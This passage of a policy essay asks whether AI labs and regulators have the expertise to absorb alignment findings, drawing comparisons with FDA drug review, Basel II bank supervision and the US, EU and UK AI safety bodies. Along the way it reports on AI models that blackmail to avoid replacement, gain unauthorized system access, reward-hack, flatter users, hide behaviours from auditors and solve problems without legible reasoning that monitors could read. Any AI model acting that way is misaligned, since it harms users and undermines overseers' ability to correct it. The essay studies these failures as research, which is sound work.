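The lab also has to decide which models will write and grade the training data. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4 draft the advice conversations because the larger Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour that the training was meant to remove. The researchers got worse results when they selected transcripts with the preference model they normally used to score answers in training than when they used a language model instructed to look for misbehaviour. They think the preference model was poor at recognising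 good behaviour in these situations. A lab that used its most capable model and its usual grader by default could therefore train the wrong behaviour into its model. Specialists could catch this early by reading a sample of the transcripts. Otherwise, the lab would learn of it from a disappointing result on the held-out test.

Engineers without specialist colleagues might hand this work to AI agents. According to *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a 2026 forum post, agents that optimize a metric for an alignment task often misunderstand the spirit of the task. Independent runs also tend to arrive at the same strategies and failures, so an engineer who repeats a run and gets the same answer may mistake a shared error for confirmation. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that such automated research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe even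 if no agent is trying to deceive them.

The regulator has to turn the finding into something it can ask for. It should ask whether the developer trained the model on cases resembling the test, including AI-generated cases, and require results from tests the developer did not train on.

Specifying such a test is the hard part. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study in which AI agents tried to correct flaws in other models, sets two criteria for a held-out test. It must probe the same mechanism as the tests used in training, and its cases must come from a different distribution, for example a new subject or a different format. For blackmail, the regulator might ask for a scenario in which a model that manages a factory could avoid replacement by falsifying a safety inspection. The model would still be doing harm to protect itself, but the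 scenario looks nothing like the published ones.

A regulator that asks only for "an additional test" may get one that the developer generated in the same way as its training data, which would probably give another excellent score. It may also get a test that measures something unrelated, which might give a poor score that has nothing to do with blackmail. An official could spot either problem by comparing the test cases with samples of the training data.

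### Exploitation

A fix can work in a small experiment and still go wrong in the full training run. Anthropic's researchers apply a fix to a large run, then watch for both the expected improvement and unexpected changes. The specialist lab needs people who know what else might change, because if it checks only the blackmail rate, it may miss a new problem until users report it.

A fix can also leave the old problem in place. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on insecure computer code, which can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. They then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless answers. The misbehaviour almost disappeared on the standard test. But when the model was given coding instructions that resembled the insecure-code data, it still misbehaved substantially on two of the eight test questions. A lab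 that ran only the standard test would release this model, and customers who write code would be the most likely to encounter the misbehaviour.

The regulator acts on the finding by accepting the developer's evidence, rejecting it or asking for more. Its staff need to know that a held-out test loses some of its value when a developer uses it to choose between versions of a model. Chen, Wen and Kirchner guarded against this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the blog version of the study with the two criteria. They used a held-out benchmark to pick the best training method for further testing, then judged that method with Petri, an open-ended audit that had played no part in the choice. A regulator could ask a developer which tests influenced its choice of model. If staff do not know to ask, a developer could try fifty versions and report the one with the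 best held-out score, which could then fall when someone else tests the model.

Judging a clean audit also takes some expertise. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, gave 56 language models hidden behaviours and had an AI agent look for them. The agent's success varied greatly with how each model had been trained. Models that had learned their hidden behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations, and extra training against confessing made auditing harder still. The agent did best with black-box tools, which do not look inside the model. That is mildly encouraging for regulators, who may have no access to a model's internals, but they would still need someone who can judge how far to trust a clean result for a given model.

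### Why alignment findings are hard to absorb

Cohen and Levinthal expected knowledge to be hard to absorb when it is complex, unwritten or fast-moving. Much alignment research is all three, and its results may also depend on which AI model was studied.

**Results may not transfer between models.** OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested Tice and colleagues' reported finding that training on documents about well-behaved AIs improves a model's behaviour and training on documents about misbehaving AIs worsens it. OpenAI repeated the training with about 230,000 documents of each kind on a model similar to its o4-mini, then added the kind of reasoning training that such models receive.

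On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the results followed the expected order, though the differences were smaller than in the original study. On most of the more realistic chat tests, the kind of document the model had read made little difference. On agentic tests, neither kind had a significant effect on average.

Two months later, Kutasov and colleagues reported that documents about good behaviour did help and that the effect lasted. The two results are compatible. OpenAI used fictional scenarios in which an AI chooses an action, whereas Anthropic's documents described its constitution and Claude's character at length. OpenAI also left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, and it called its experiments preliminary. A specialist can list these differences, but nobody has established which matter. A lab that read only one of the papers could easily make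 the wrong decision about its own model.

Results sometimes transfer. The training methods in Chen and colleagues' study still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones they started with, although those were far smaller than frontier labs' models. But Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that gaps in their understanding limit how well they can predict their methods' effects in new settings. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic increasingly needs to examine the insides of its models to anticipate how training will shape their alignment. If the company that developed these methods is unsure how they will transfer, other labs have good reason to test them on their own models before relying on them.

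**Small changes in setup matter.** The 19% rate without rewritten answers is one example. Another is consistency training, which teaches a model to give similar answers to related questions and needs few human labels. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tried seven versions of it on 108 models that had learned some form of misbehaviour. The training generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, but increased sycophancy, in which it tells users what they want to hear. Africa and Mani suspect that the main cause is how the labelling step shifts the mix of training examples, rather than the rule for choosing among answers. A lab that tested its model only for reward hacking would consider the method a success and could release a more sycophantic model.

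**Much of the know-how is unwritten.** Kutasov and colleagues warn that other organizations may find that "implementation details matter in ways we haven't documented". They consider trying many variants of a dataset one of the most important parts of their work, but reading the paper teaches little of the judgement that comes from doing this. Even their long appendix omits one of the prompts for lack of space. Other knowledge never reaches a paper. In Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026), the interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, shared some minor points because it was unlikely ever to write a paper about them. The team asked readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Anthropic's staff can hear such remarks every week and ask questions, but outsiders can read only a few of them.

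**Results go out of date within months.** One common way to monitor a model is to read the reasoning it writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A regulator that based its guidance on the older models would now be relying on a weaker check, and might not know it unless someone on its staff kept reading the documents that come with each release.

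New kinds of misbehaviour also appear. On 30 July 2026, less than three months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The models were deliberately running without their usual cyber safeguards, so the incidents are weak evidence of whether the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* work. They do show that a low score on tests for blackmail, sabotage and framing doesn't rule out other misbehaviour.

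### Findings that take less expertise to use

One result in *Teaching Claude Why* is much easier to apply than the rest. Anthropic already had reinforcement learning exercises in which a user makes a harmful request in chat. The researchers added tool descriptions to these exercises and varied the background instructions more, but left the users' requests unchanged. The model never needed the tools, yet its honeypot scores improved faster than with the original exercises, by a small but significant margin.

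The engineering lab could copy this change without a constitution, a new grader or any view on what good ethical reasoning looks like. It would need to know that its exercises lacked tools, and it would still want a held-out test to confirm the gain, but it would lose little if the change did nothing.

AI agents may also reduce the expertise that a lab needs, at least for problems that researchers already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues gave agents ten such problems, including sycophancy and deception. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and tested it on a small model for about half an hour, repeating this cycle for up to 48 hours. For all ten problems, the leading method also improved the score on a held-out benchmark. The agents outperformed the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on every problem for which the researchers had offered one. That comparison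 favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Starting from a researcher's idea did not improve the agents' results. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

The engineering lab could probably use such agents to reduce sycophancy, which has good public benchmarks. But when the agents optimized a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. In the main experiments, the researchers chose and validated three to five varied benchmarks for each problem and kept another hidden. A lab without specialists would have to find someone to do that, and a newly discovered kind of misbehaviour may have no benchmarks.

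## Evidence on absorptive capacity in regulators outside AI

Cohen and Levinthal's theory covers both how organizations learn and why they invest in the ability to learn. Its account of learning starts from individual psychology, so it should apply to civil servants as well as industrial chemists. But it explains investment by profit, with companies building expertise because using outside knowledge earns them money. A public body needs some other reason to build expertise, and it may not have a strong one.

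### How public bodies differ from firms

Drug regulators don't lose customers to competitors when they fail to learn, as companies do, but they still face penalties, and some of these discourage careful learning. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) studied deadlines at the US Food and Drug Administration in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They point out that a missed deadline is visible to anyone and can quickly lead to a budget cut. The harm from a poor decision is uncertain and hard to measure, and it may take years to appear. An agency facing deadlines therefore has good reason to put speed ahead of understanding.

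The law also determines what an agency works on. The calculator manufacturers that fell behind in electronics could leave the industry, but an agency that falls behind usually keeps its responsibilities and goes on making decisions it no longer understands well. But the law can also make information much easier to obtain, because a company that needs a regulator's approval has to bring it evidence. The regulator still has to understand that evidence, and Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, note that a regulator can require a company to make a system transparent and still be unable to tell whether it is.

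Governments also find it harder to hire specialists, because they mostly recruit through formal procedures and on fixed pay scales, and so struggle to match what companies offer. They can't buy a small company to get its staff, as large companies can. One solution is to charge the industry. The FDA began collecting fees from drug manufacturers in 1992, when approvals had fallen behind for lack of staff, according to Insurance Journal's *Riskier Drugs Tied to Faster U.S. Approval, Industry Financing* (2008). By 2008 those fees paid for more than half of the budget and staff for drug review, and critics worried that the agency had become too dependent on the companies it regulated.

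Regulators depend on industry for information as well as money, and even an agency with good scientists cannot learn from evidence it doesn't receive. Earlier scholars cited by Carpenter and colleagues argued that politicians sometimes create this dependence deliberately, because an agency that relies on private interests for its facts is easier to control. The head of one biotechnology company told BioSpace that gene therapy developers share almost no data with each other (*Why Industry Is Questioning FDA’s Data-Sharing Push in Cell and Gene Therapy*). The same article cites a study of 20 trials, only four of which reported the same clinical evidence to the FDA and to its European counterpart.

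Finally, a regulator acts on behalf of other people. A company can try out a promising method and accept the loss if it fails. If a drug regulator does the same and the method fails, patients may be harmed, and the regulator has to defend its decision to courts and legislators. A regulator may therefore be right to wait for stronger evidence than a company would want, so slow use of a finding does not by itself show low absorptive capacity.

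A public body also needs more than expertise. An agency with excellent scientists could still lack inspectors, for example. Risk & Regulation's *Capacity in regulation* lists the capacity to organize regulatory processes, monitor and enforce, and bring dispersed agencies and stakeholders together.

### Gene therapies and self-driving vehicles

Few researchers have studied absorptive capacity in regulators directly. *Running to Stand Still* (2019), an APPAM conference panel, was still raising the question of how to measure an agency's technical knowledge. Its organizer, Ann Keller of the University of California, Berkeley, later led a study for a George Washington University series on regulation and innovation, described in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Next Frontier*. In *Regulatory Capacity*, published in September 2026, Keller and colleagues asked whether public organizations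 use any of the strategies that companies use to keep up with fast-moving technology.

They compared how American regulators dealt with gene therapies, including the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and with connected and autonomous vehicles, which exchange data with their surroundings or drive themselves. They chose these technologies because each might require regulators to develop new expertise. For gene therapies, they looked at the experience of regulators and companies during applications to test treatments in people and during the trials that follow. Keller's earlier work on the same technologies relied heavily on interviews. *Comparing regulatory processes in genome editing and autonomous vehicles* (Mukherjee, Posch and colleagues, 2023) drew on 33 interviews with experts on innovation and governance, and *Public Sector Technical Capacity* (Keller and Taymor, 2019) combined interviews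 with numerical indicators of the FDA's scientific capacity.

The 2026 study found that public bodies use several strategies to support their decisions with "relevant, and even ample, expertise". Some of these resemble what companies do. But Keller and colleagues emphasize that public bodies, unlike companies, treat absorptive capacity as a public good, which benefits many people at once and which nobody can easily be kept from using. In the practices they call "convening" and "seeding", an agency uses its own resources to help people outside it understand, translate and use new knowledge.

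Judging by their names, convening means bringing outsiders together to learn from each other, and seeding means giving early support to expertise that then grows elsewhere. In the 1989 model, a company does research partly to raise g, the fraction of outside knowledge it can absorb. An agency that convenes or seeds is paying to raise the g of companies, universities and other public bodies. A company would rarely do that for its rivals, but it makes sense for an agency, because applicants who understand the safety science will probably submit better evidence and the agency can draw on a larger group of informed outsiders.

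An FDA roundtable on gene therapy, though not an example from the study, suggests how convening might work in practice. According to BioPharma Dive, many participants asked the agency to share more of what it learns from applications, because only the regulator sees every company's. But Don Kohn, a scientist who has developed gene therapies, used the meeting to ask for lighter testing requirements when production moves from a university to a company. A meeting that informs a regulator also gives the industry a chance to lobby it, so the agency needs enough expertise to judge which requests are scientifically reasonable.

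The gene-therapy case fits the theory of prior related knowledge well. Keller and Taymor found that the FDA's experience with earlier gene therapies prepared it adequately to handle CRISPR treatments, and that it kept up a visible presence in the scientific communities developing them. But they chose the FDA as a likely "best-case" example because it has unusually strong support from Congress and a legal basis dating to the 1930s, so most agencies will find it harder to handle new technologies.

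The FDA's position may also have weakened. Companies and investors surveyed for *Regulatory Pathway for Cell and Gene Therapies in the United States* (2024) complained of staff turnover, a lack of transparency and administrative inefficiency. They have a financial interest in faster approval, so their complaints may be somewhat exaggerated, but turnover matters a good deal if expertise builds up in individual staff. In June 2026 the head of the office that reviews gene therapies also left, and the acting director of the FDA's biologics centre took over the office while still running the centre, according to Gardner's *Top FDA gene and cell therapy regulator to step down* (2026).

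The comparison with vehicles is harder to interpret, because the regulators differ in legal authority as well as in knowledge. The FDA alone decides whether a gene therapy can go into trials. For vehicles, one federal agency sets safety standards, another oversees commercial trucks and buses, states license drivers, and federal and state transport departments manage roads and signals. Separating the regulation of drivers from that of vehicles stops making sense when the vehicle drives itself. Mukherjee and colleagues found that people working on CRISPR largely agreed that it would reduce medical harm, whereas people working on vehicles disagreed about whether self-driving cars would make roads safer. They attribute such differences partly to how regulation is organized. If vehicle regulators made less use of outside research, it could be because they knew less, because no single body had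 the power to act, or because experts had not agreed on what the risk was.

This research is good evidence that public bodies can build technical expertise and that some work hard at it. It is much weaker evidence about whether that expertise leads them to use findings directly, because it covers strategies for gaining knowledge and does not trace particular findings to particular decisions.

### What predicts officials' use of research

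In *The Extent and Determinants of the Utilization of University Research in Government Agencies*, Landry, Lamari and Amara (2003) used survey answers from 833 officials in Canadian government agencies, the same number as Amara and colleagues surveyed. They treated use as a series of stages: officials received university research relevant to their work, read and understood it, discussed it in meetings, cited it in their own documents, tried to get others to use it, and finally saw it influence decisions in their unit. The early stages correspond roughly to acquisition and assimilation, and the last comes closest to direct use.

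The use of research varied widely between policy areas. In a statistical analysis that held other factors constant, four things predicted use: adaptation of the research for its users, the effort officials put into obtaining it, their links with researchers, and the organizational setting in which they worked. The kind of research made no clear difference, and neither did whether researchers had aimed to advance scholarship or to meet users' needs.

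None of these predictors measures what officials knew about a subject before the research reached them. Effort and contact are related to expertise, since people who know a field can search it more easily and know more people in it. But an official with little technical training could also phone a researcher every week. The result for adaptation supports the idea that someone else can do part of the work of absorption, which would reduce the expertise the user needs.

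The survey has two further problems as evidence about expertise. Officials reported their own use of research and their own contact with researchers, so those who like to think of themselves as well informed may have overstated both. It is also unclear whether contact leads to use, because an official who has used a study successfully has a reason to get to know its author. Contact still seems to matter at least as visibly as expertise in ordinary policy work. But most of that work is less technical than alignment research, where talking to a researcher may not be enough for an official who lacks the background to follow the conversation.

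### Staffing and drug review at the FDA

The nearest thing to causal evidence comes from a period when FDA staffing changed considerably. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew, Smith and colleagues, 2003) examined 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000. Review times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 additional staff. The amount of staff funding seemed to matter much more than whether it came from taxpayers or industry fees.

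The paper estimated how an application's chance of approval at any given time varied with the number of staff in the FDA's drug centre. *Commands and Estimates*, Carpenter's technical notes on the paper, shows how the result held up under different statistical assumptions. The models accounted for the company applying, the disease the drug treated and the year of submission. The typical review took roughly two years, and in five of the models, 100 more staff were associated with a reduction of 2.4 to 6.0 months. The drug centre had about 1,300 staff on average, so 100 more would be an increase of about 8%. The size of the effect is uncertain, but the effect appears consistently.

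Carpenter stresses that the analysis is observational, so other changes at the time could have produced some of the effect. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues report in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts (PDUFA)* that approval times were already falling by about 1.7% a year before the 1992 law that introduced industry fees. Controlling for the year of submission accounts for a steady decline like this, but it works less well for a sudden change. Under the 1992 law, the FDA accepted deadlines, which it had not faced in the previous two decades, in return for the fees that paid for new staff. Some of the gain in speed attributed to staff may therefore be due to the deadlines.

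Even if the whole effect came from staff, faster review would not show better use of research. A larger team can clear its files sooner without understanding pharmacology any better, so the number of staff is a poor measure of what they know.

Carpenter and colleagues found in 2012 that FDA approvals piled up just before deadlines, and that drugs approved at those times later had more safety problems, including market withdrawals and severe warnings. An earlier study, reported by Insurance Journal, found that withdrawals were 5.5 times more common for those drugs and the most serious warnings 4.4 times more likely. That study provoked a debate with FDA officials, and neither study was an experiment. Evidence from the agency's advisory committees suggests that the problems arise because reviewers close to a deadline have less time for final deliberation and for working out how to tell doctors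 about a drug's risks. The same experts can thus make worse decisions when they have less time, which can be mistaken for a lack of expertise.

Another result is more relevant to learning. Large drug companies had been getting faster FDA approvals than small ones, and some people suspected that they had captured the agency. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) tested this on 766 new drugs from 1979 to 2000 in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*. They concluded that large companies' advantage came mainly from the FDA's familiarity with frequent applicants and from favourable treatment of the first drugs for a disease. The effect of familiarity grew when companies merged.

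Faster approval of drugs from familiar companies looks like relative absorptive capacity in a public body. Reviewers who have read a company's earlier applications know how it designs trials and presents data, so they can probably understand its next application more quickly. But familiarity may also make reviewers more trusting, and we can't tell from approval times alone whether trust or understanding speeds up approval. If understanding were the reason, drugs from familiar companies should have had no more safety problems after approval than other drugs.

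### Bank supervisors and the Basel II rules

Banks must hold capital, which is money from shareholders and retained profits that can absorb losses. International rules set the minimum as a share of the bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Under the first set of rules, a typical mortgage counted at 50% of its value. Basel II, which the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision published in 2004, let a bank use its own models to estimate how risky its loans were if its national supervisor approved the models.

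A small change in a bank's risk model could save it a lot of money. Suppose a bank has £100 million of mortgages and must hold capital of 8% of their risk-weighted value. At a risk weight of 50%, it needs £4 million. If its model gives a weight of 15%, it needs only £1.2 million and can lend or pay out the other £2.8 million. The supervisor's approval of the model was meant to ensure that the lower figure reflected lower risk.

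This put the supervisor in much the same position as a regulator reading a developer's report of a 0% blackmail rate. A bank could fit its model to five years of default data, and if those were good years, the model would make the bank's loans look safe. The model would pass a simple check against recent results, because few borrowers default in a boom. The supervisor had to know that the check was weak, ask what would happen in a recession, and judge whether the bank's answer was credible. That took statisticians who understood credit models, and banks were hiring them too.

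Some evidence suggests that bank supervisors failed to detect errors in risk models. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied loans from German banks that began using their own models after the Basel II reform. The models underestimated the share of loans that would default by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Yet banks charged higher interest on the loans covered by the models, which suggests that they knew the risk was greater than the models implied. Banks that stood to gain more also underreported risk by more. The loan data do not show whether the supervisors who approved these models missed the underestimates or noticed them and let them pass.

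In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let the largest investment banks calculate their capital with their own models, following Basel II standards. Bear Stearns, one of those banks, met its capital requirement right up to its collapse in March 2008. That September, the SEC's inspector general reported that staff overseeing the bank had noticed many warning signs, including heavy exposure to mortgage securities, high borrowing and weaknesses in how the bank managed mortgage risk, but had not acted to limit any of these risks. SEC managers contested parts of the report. By its account, the staff had obtained the information and understood enough of it to worry, but failed at exploitation, the last stage of absorptive capacity.

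The SEC still had little expertise. Stephen Labaton reported in *The New York Times* in October 2008 that it had assigned seven people to examine the investment banks' parent companies, which had controlled more than $4 trillion in assets. Seven people could hardly have checked the banks' models in depth. Even a larger team would have been hampered because the banks took part voluntarily. When the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme, he said that voluntary regulation did not work.

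On 29 June 2007, Britain's Financial Services Authority told Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, that it could use its own models, though the regulator had the legal power to refuse. Less than a month later, the bank announced a 30% increase in its interim dividend, citing the capital that the approval had freed. In September it suffered the first run on a major British bank in more than a century. The approval had let the bank plan to pay out more money shortly before it needed all it had, but did not bring the bank down by itself. The immediate cause was that the bank could no longer borrow from the markets that funded its mortgages.

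The authority's internal auditors reviewed the case in 2008 and found that too few people had supervised the bank, that managers had overseen the work weakly, and that supervisors had not pressed the bank about its dependence on market funding. They also found that supervisors had not made proper use of the risk information they already had. The *Turner Review*, which the authority's chairman published in 2009, traced much of this to a philosophy of supervision based on the belief that markets mostly correct themselves and that a bank's own managers are primarily responsible for controlling its risks.

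Supervisors who believe that banks understand their own risks best will see little need to hire people who can check, and without such people they are unlikely to discover that the belief is wrong. This makes it difficult to tell whether they lack expertise or will. The pattern is close to the lock-out that Cohen and Levinthal described.

On balance, a lack of will explains the British and American failures better than a lack of expertise, because supervisors in both countries had at least some of the relevant information and did not press the banks. Weak legal authority also mattered in the American case. A lack of expertise is a more plausible explanation for the German models, where the errors were small, technical and profitable to hide. Even there, a supervisor who found the error would have needed the will to tell a bank to hold more capital while its foreign competitors were holding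 less.

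## Technical staff in government AI bodies and the findings they have used

The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have each set up a public body to test or supervise the most advanced AI models. A good test of whether expertise limits the use of research would compare bodies that have the same powers but different staff. These three differ in both, and also in money, leadership and access to models. This is how they stood in late 2026:

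| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | AI safety unit in the European Commission's AI Office | AI Security Institute |
| Money | $10 million a year | From the Commission's budget | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October |
| Staff | A very small team | 36 to 40 people | More than 100 technical staff |
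| Power over developers | None | The Commission can demand documents, evaluate models, request access and impose fines | None |
| Access to models before release | Voluntary | Testing before release is mostly outside the AI Act | Voluntary |
| Leadership | Acting director | Commission officials | Two directors, who replaced an interim director during 2026 |

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies, often with British help. The number of institutes is a poor measure of expertise, though, since one may have five engineers and another a hundred.

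### The United States

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and Congress at first neither authorized nor funded it, according to *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (Reich, 2025). Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford University, joined in April 2024 as roughly its fifth employee, on loan from Stanford at no cost to the government. The department paid for the rest of the team with what Reich called "couch change" from its existing budget.

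The institute's small team included Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, who started on the same day as Reich and took charge of developing its tests. He was well placed to be a gatekeeper in Cohen and Levinthal's sense, but he had few colleagues to pass findings on to. The institute also had a narrow remit, testing models mainly for dangers to national security, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Reich stresses that it never certified a model as safe.

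Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously to write the centre into law and authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient. He proposed one amendment to raise it to $100 million and another to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. He withdrew both, saying that nobody yet knew the right numbers.

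The centre lost two directors in 2026. One was hired in April and fired within days, and the next resigned after a few months, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The head of the centre's parent institute has since also served as its acting director.

It has also stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why its reports on the safety of certain AI systems had suddenly stopped appearing. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that the administration might alter or tone down findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

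The officials' account doesn't establish why publication stopped. Without publication, other governments and researchers can no longer get what the centre learns, even if they have the expertise to understand it. The centre's own use of research is also harder to trace, because an unpublished evaluation may still influence a decision inside the government. The lack of visible use since the summer is therefore weak evidence that its staff are not using findings.

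The centre needs companies' consent to access their models. Reich thought in 2025 that this consent was fairly secure, because outside tests let a company say that it was not assessing itself and might reduce its liability after a disaster. ABC News reports that OpenAI has since asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. But companies do not have to volunteer what testers most need, such as samples of the training data. In September 2026 President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By early November his administration had not said how it would monitor the results.

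### The European Union

The European Commission has legal powers that the American centre lacks. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models and request access to them, and companies that do not comply face fines of up to 3% of global turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The change made Brussels the world's top AI regulator, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026). But the unit responsible for the work had 36 people at the end of July, or about 40 by higher counts.

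The Commission sent its first requests for information that August. These requests can obtain material that an institute could only ask for, because companies have to hand it over, but the staff must then understand it. If five developers each released four major models a year, a unit of 36 people would have less than two person-years for each model, even if everyone worked on nothing else. That might be enough time to read a company's evidence closely and ask whether it had trained the model on cases like the test, but probably not to repeat many of the company's experiments.

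The EU AI Act Newsletter, summarizing New York Times reporting, describes proposals for a larger staff. New staff would help most if some had trained or tested models themselves. A unit that doubled in size by hiring lawyers could send more requests but still accept a reported 0% blackmail rate without questioning it.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has the largest staff of the three. By March 2026 the AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, had tested over 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026). The institute puts its funding at £66 million a year. It also has priority access to publicly funded computing and can award more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers.

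ABC News puts the American centre's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, and the gap is widening. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, or about $161 million according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The Treasury did not say how many years the money would cover, so adding it to the £66 million would not give a reliable annual budget.

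The institute cannot compel companies to act. Britain has no single AI law, and the institute's findings and guidance are nonbinding, as Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* notes. The institute also depends on the goodwill of the companies and the American government for access to models.

On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the British institute until American authorities had tested them, according to Politico reporting cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior American official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the institute regained access after 17 days.

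Those 17 days come close to a natural experiment. The institute had essentially the same people throughout, with the same knowledge and budget, but they could not test the newest models. They could still read papers and build new tests, but they could not find out whether a known problem, such as a model recognizing that it was in a test, was present in those models before the public got them. The episode was short and did no obvious lasting harm, but it shows that expert staff can suddenly lose the means to apply what they know.

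### What the headcounts cover

The British and European figures count different groups, so they do not show that Britain has about three times as much expertise as the European Union. The British figure counts only technical staff, not the institute's policy, operations and strategy teams. The European figure covers a whole unit, which may include people who write legal requests or manage others, but it leaves out officials elsewhere in the AI Office.

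The American centre's staff are hard to count for another reason. Reich was legally a full-time government employee, but Stanford paid his salary. A count based on the centre's payroll costs would have missed him, while a headcount would have included him even though he was due to return to Stanford.

Not all of Britain's technical staff specialize in alignment. The AI Security Institute lists seven examples of its research areas: cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control, autonomy, influence on people, and society's resilience. If 100 people were spread evenly across the seven, about 14 would work on alignment, though the real split is probably uneven. People who work on control or autonomy would also understand much of the alignment literature, but an expert on AI-assisted hacking may know little about why training on one set of scenarios fails to carry over to another.

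The backgrounds of senior staff are better evidence of prior related knowledge than the total number of staff. In mid-2026 the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had led OpenAI's governance team. People who have worked at a lab know how it trains and tests models, which should raise the institute's relative absorptive capacity for findings from labs, though they may also share some of the labs' assumptions.

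### Pay, hiring and turnover

Government AI bodies compete for staff with some of the richest employers in the world. The AI Security Institute's August 2026 advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* lists a salary range of £65,000 to £145,000 (roughly $87,000 to $195,000). Its *Expression of Interest* for research scientists and engineers lists the same range. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the institute has attracted top technical people even though it pays less than the private sector.

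The institute can do this partly because it has an exception from the usual pay framework for digital and technical civil servants. At the top level, the base salary is £74,605 and a "technical allowance" adds £70,395. The institute also pays 28.97% of base salary into a pension, or about £21,600 a year at that level, but this is unlikely to close the gap with a lab that also offers shares.

The British institute could probably afford to pay some of its specialists considerably more. Salaries for 100 technical staff at £145,000 each would total £14.5 million, less than a quarter of its annual £66 million. But a government would find it hard to justify paying a researcher several times as much as the senior officials the researcher advises. Money is a more basic limit for the American centre, whose $10 million would pay about 50 people at the top British salary, with nothing left for computing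 or anything else.

Hiring also takes time. Applicants for the programme manager's post go through a screening interview, a take-home exercise, a technical interview, a behavioural interview and a conversation with senior leaders. They then need security clearance, for which they should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years. That would make it hard to hire a researcher straight from a San Francisco lab. Not every post needs this level of clearance, and the institute says it may be able to take people of any nationality. Still, if a recruit waits months to start, some of the models they know best may be out of date by then.

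Instead of money, the institute advertises direct influence on government, freedom from product pressure, and access to several frontier models before release. That access was in doubt a few weeks after the August application deadline. An interruption can weaken recruitment as well as testing if good candidates come partly to work on models they could not otherwise study.

Secondments are quicker but may not last. Reich left the American institute in January 2025 because his sabbatical was running out, he wanted to finish other work, and the institute's future under a new administration was uncertain. That March, he said he believed most of his colleagues were still there. ABC News reports that staff had left the centre by November 2026. Any replacements will need time to learn how it works.

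### Tools and test results

The clearest cases of one government body using another's technical work involve software. The British institute built Inspect, an open-source framework for running evaluations that several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Adopting Inspect is close to direct use, because testers change how they work in response to something made elsewhere.

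But Inspect is a tool, and it takes less expertise to adopt than an alignment finding does, much like the innovations built into equipment that Cohen and Levinthal describe. An institute that installs Inspect can run a published blackmail test quite easily, but it still needs a specialist to interpret the score.

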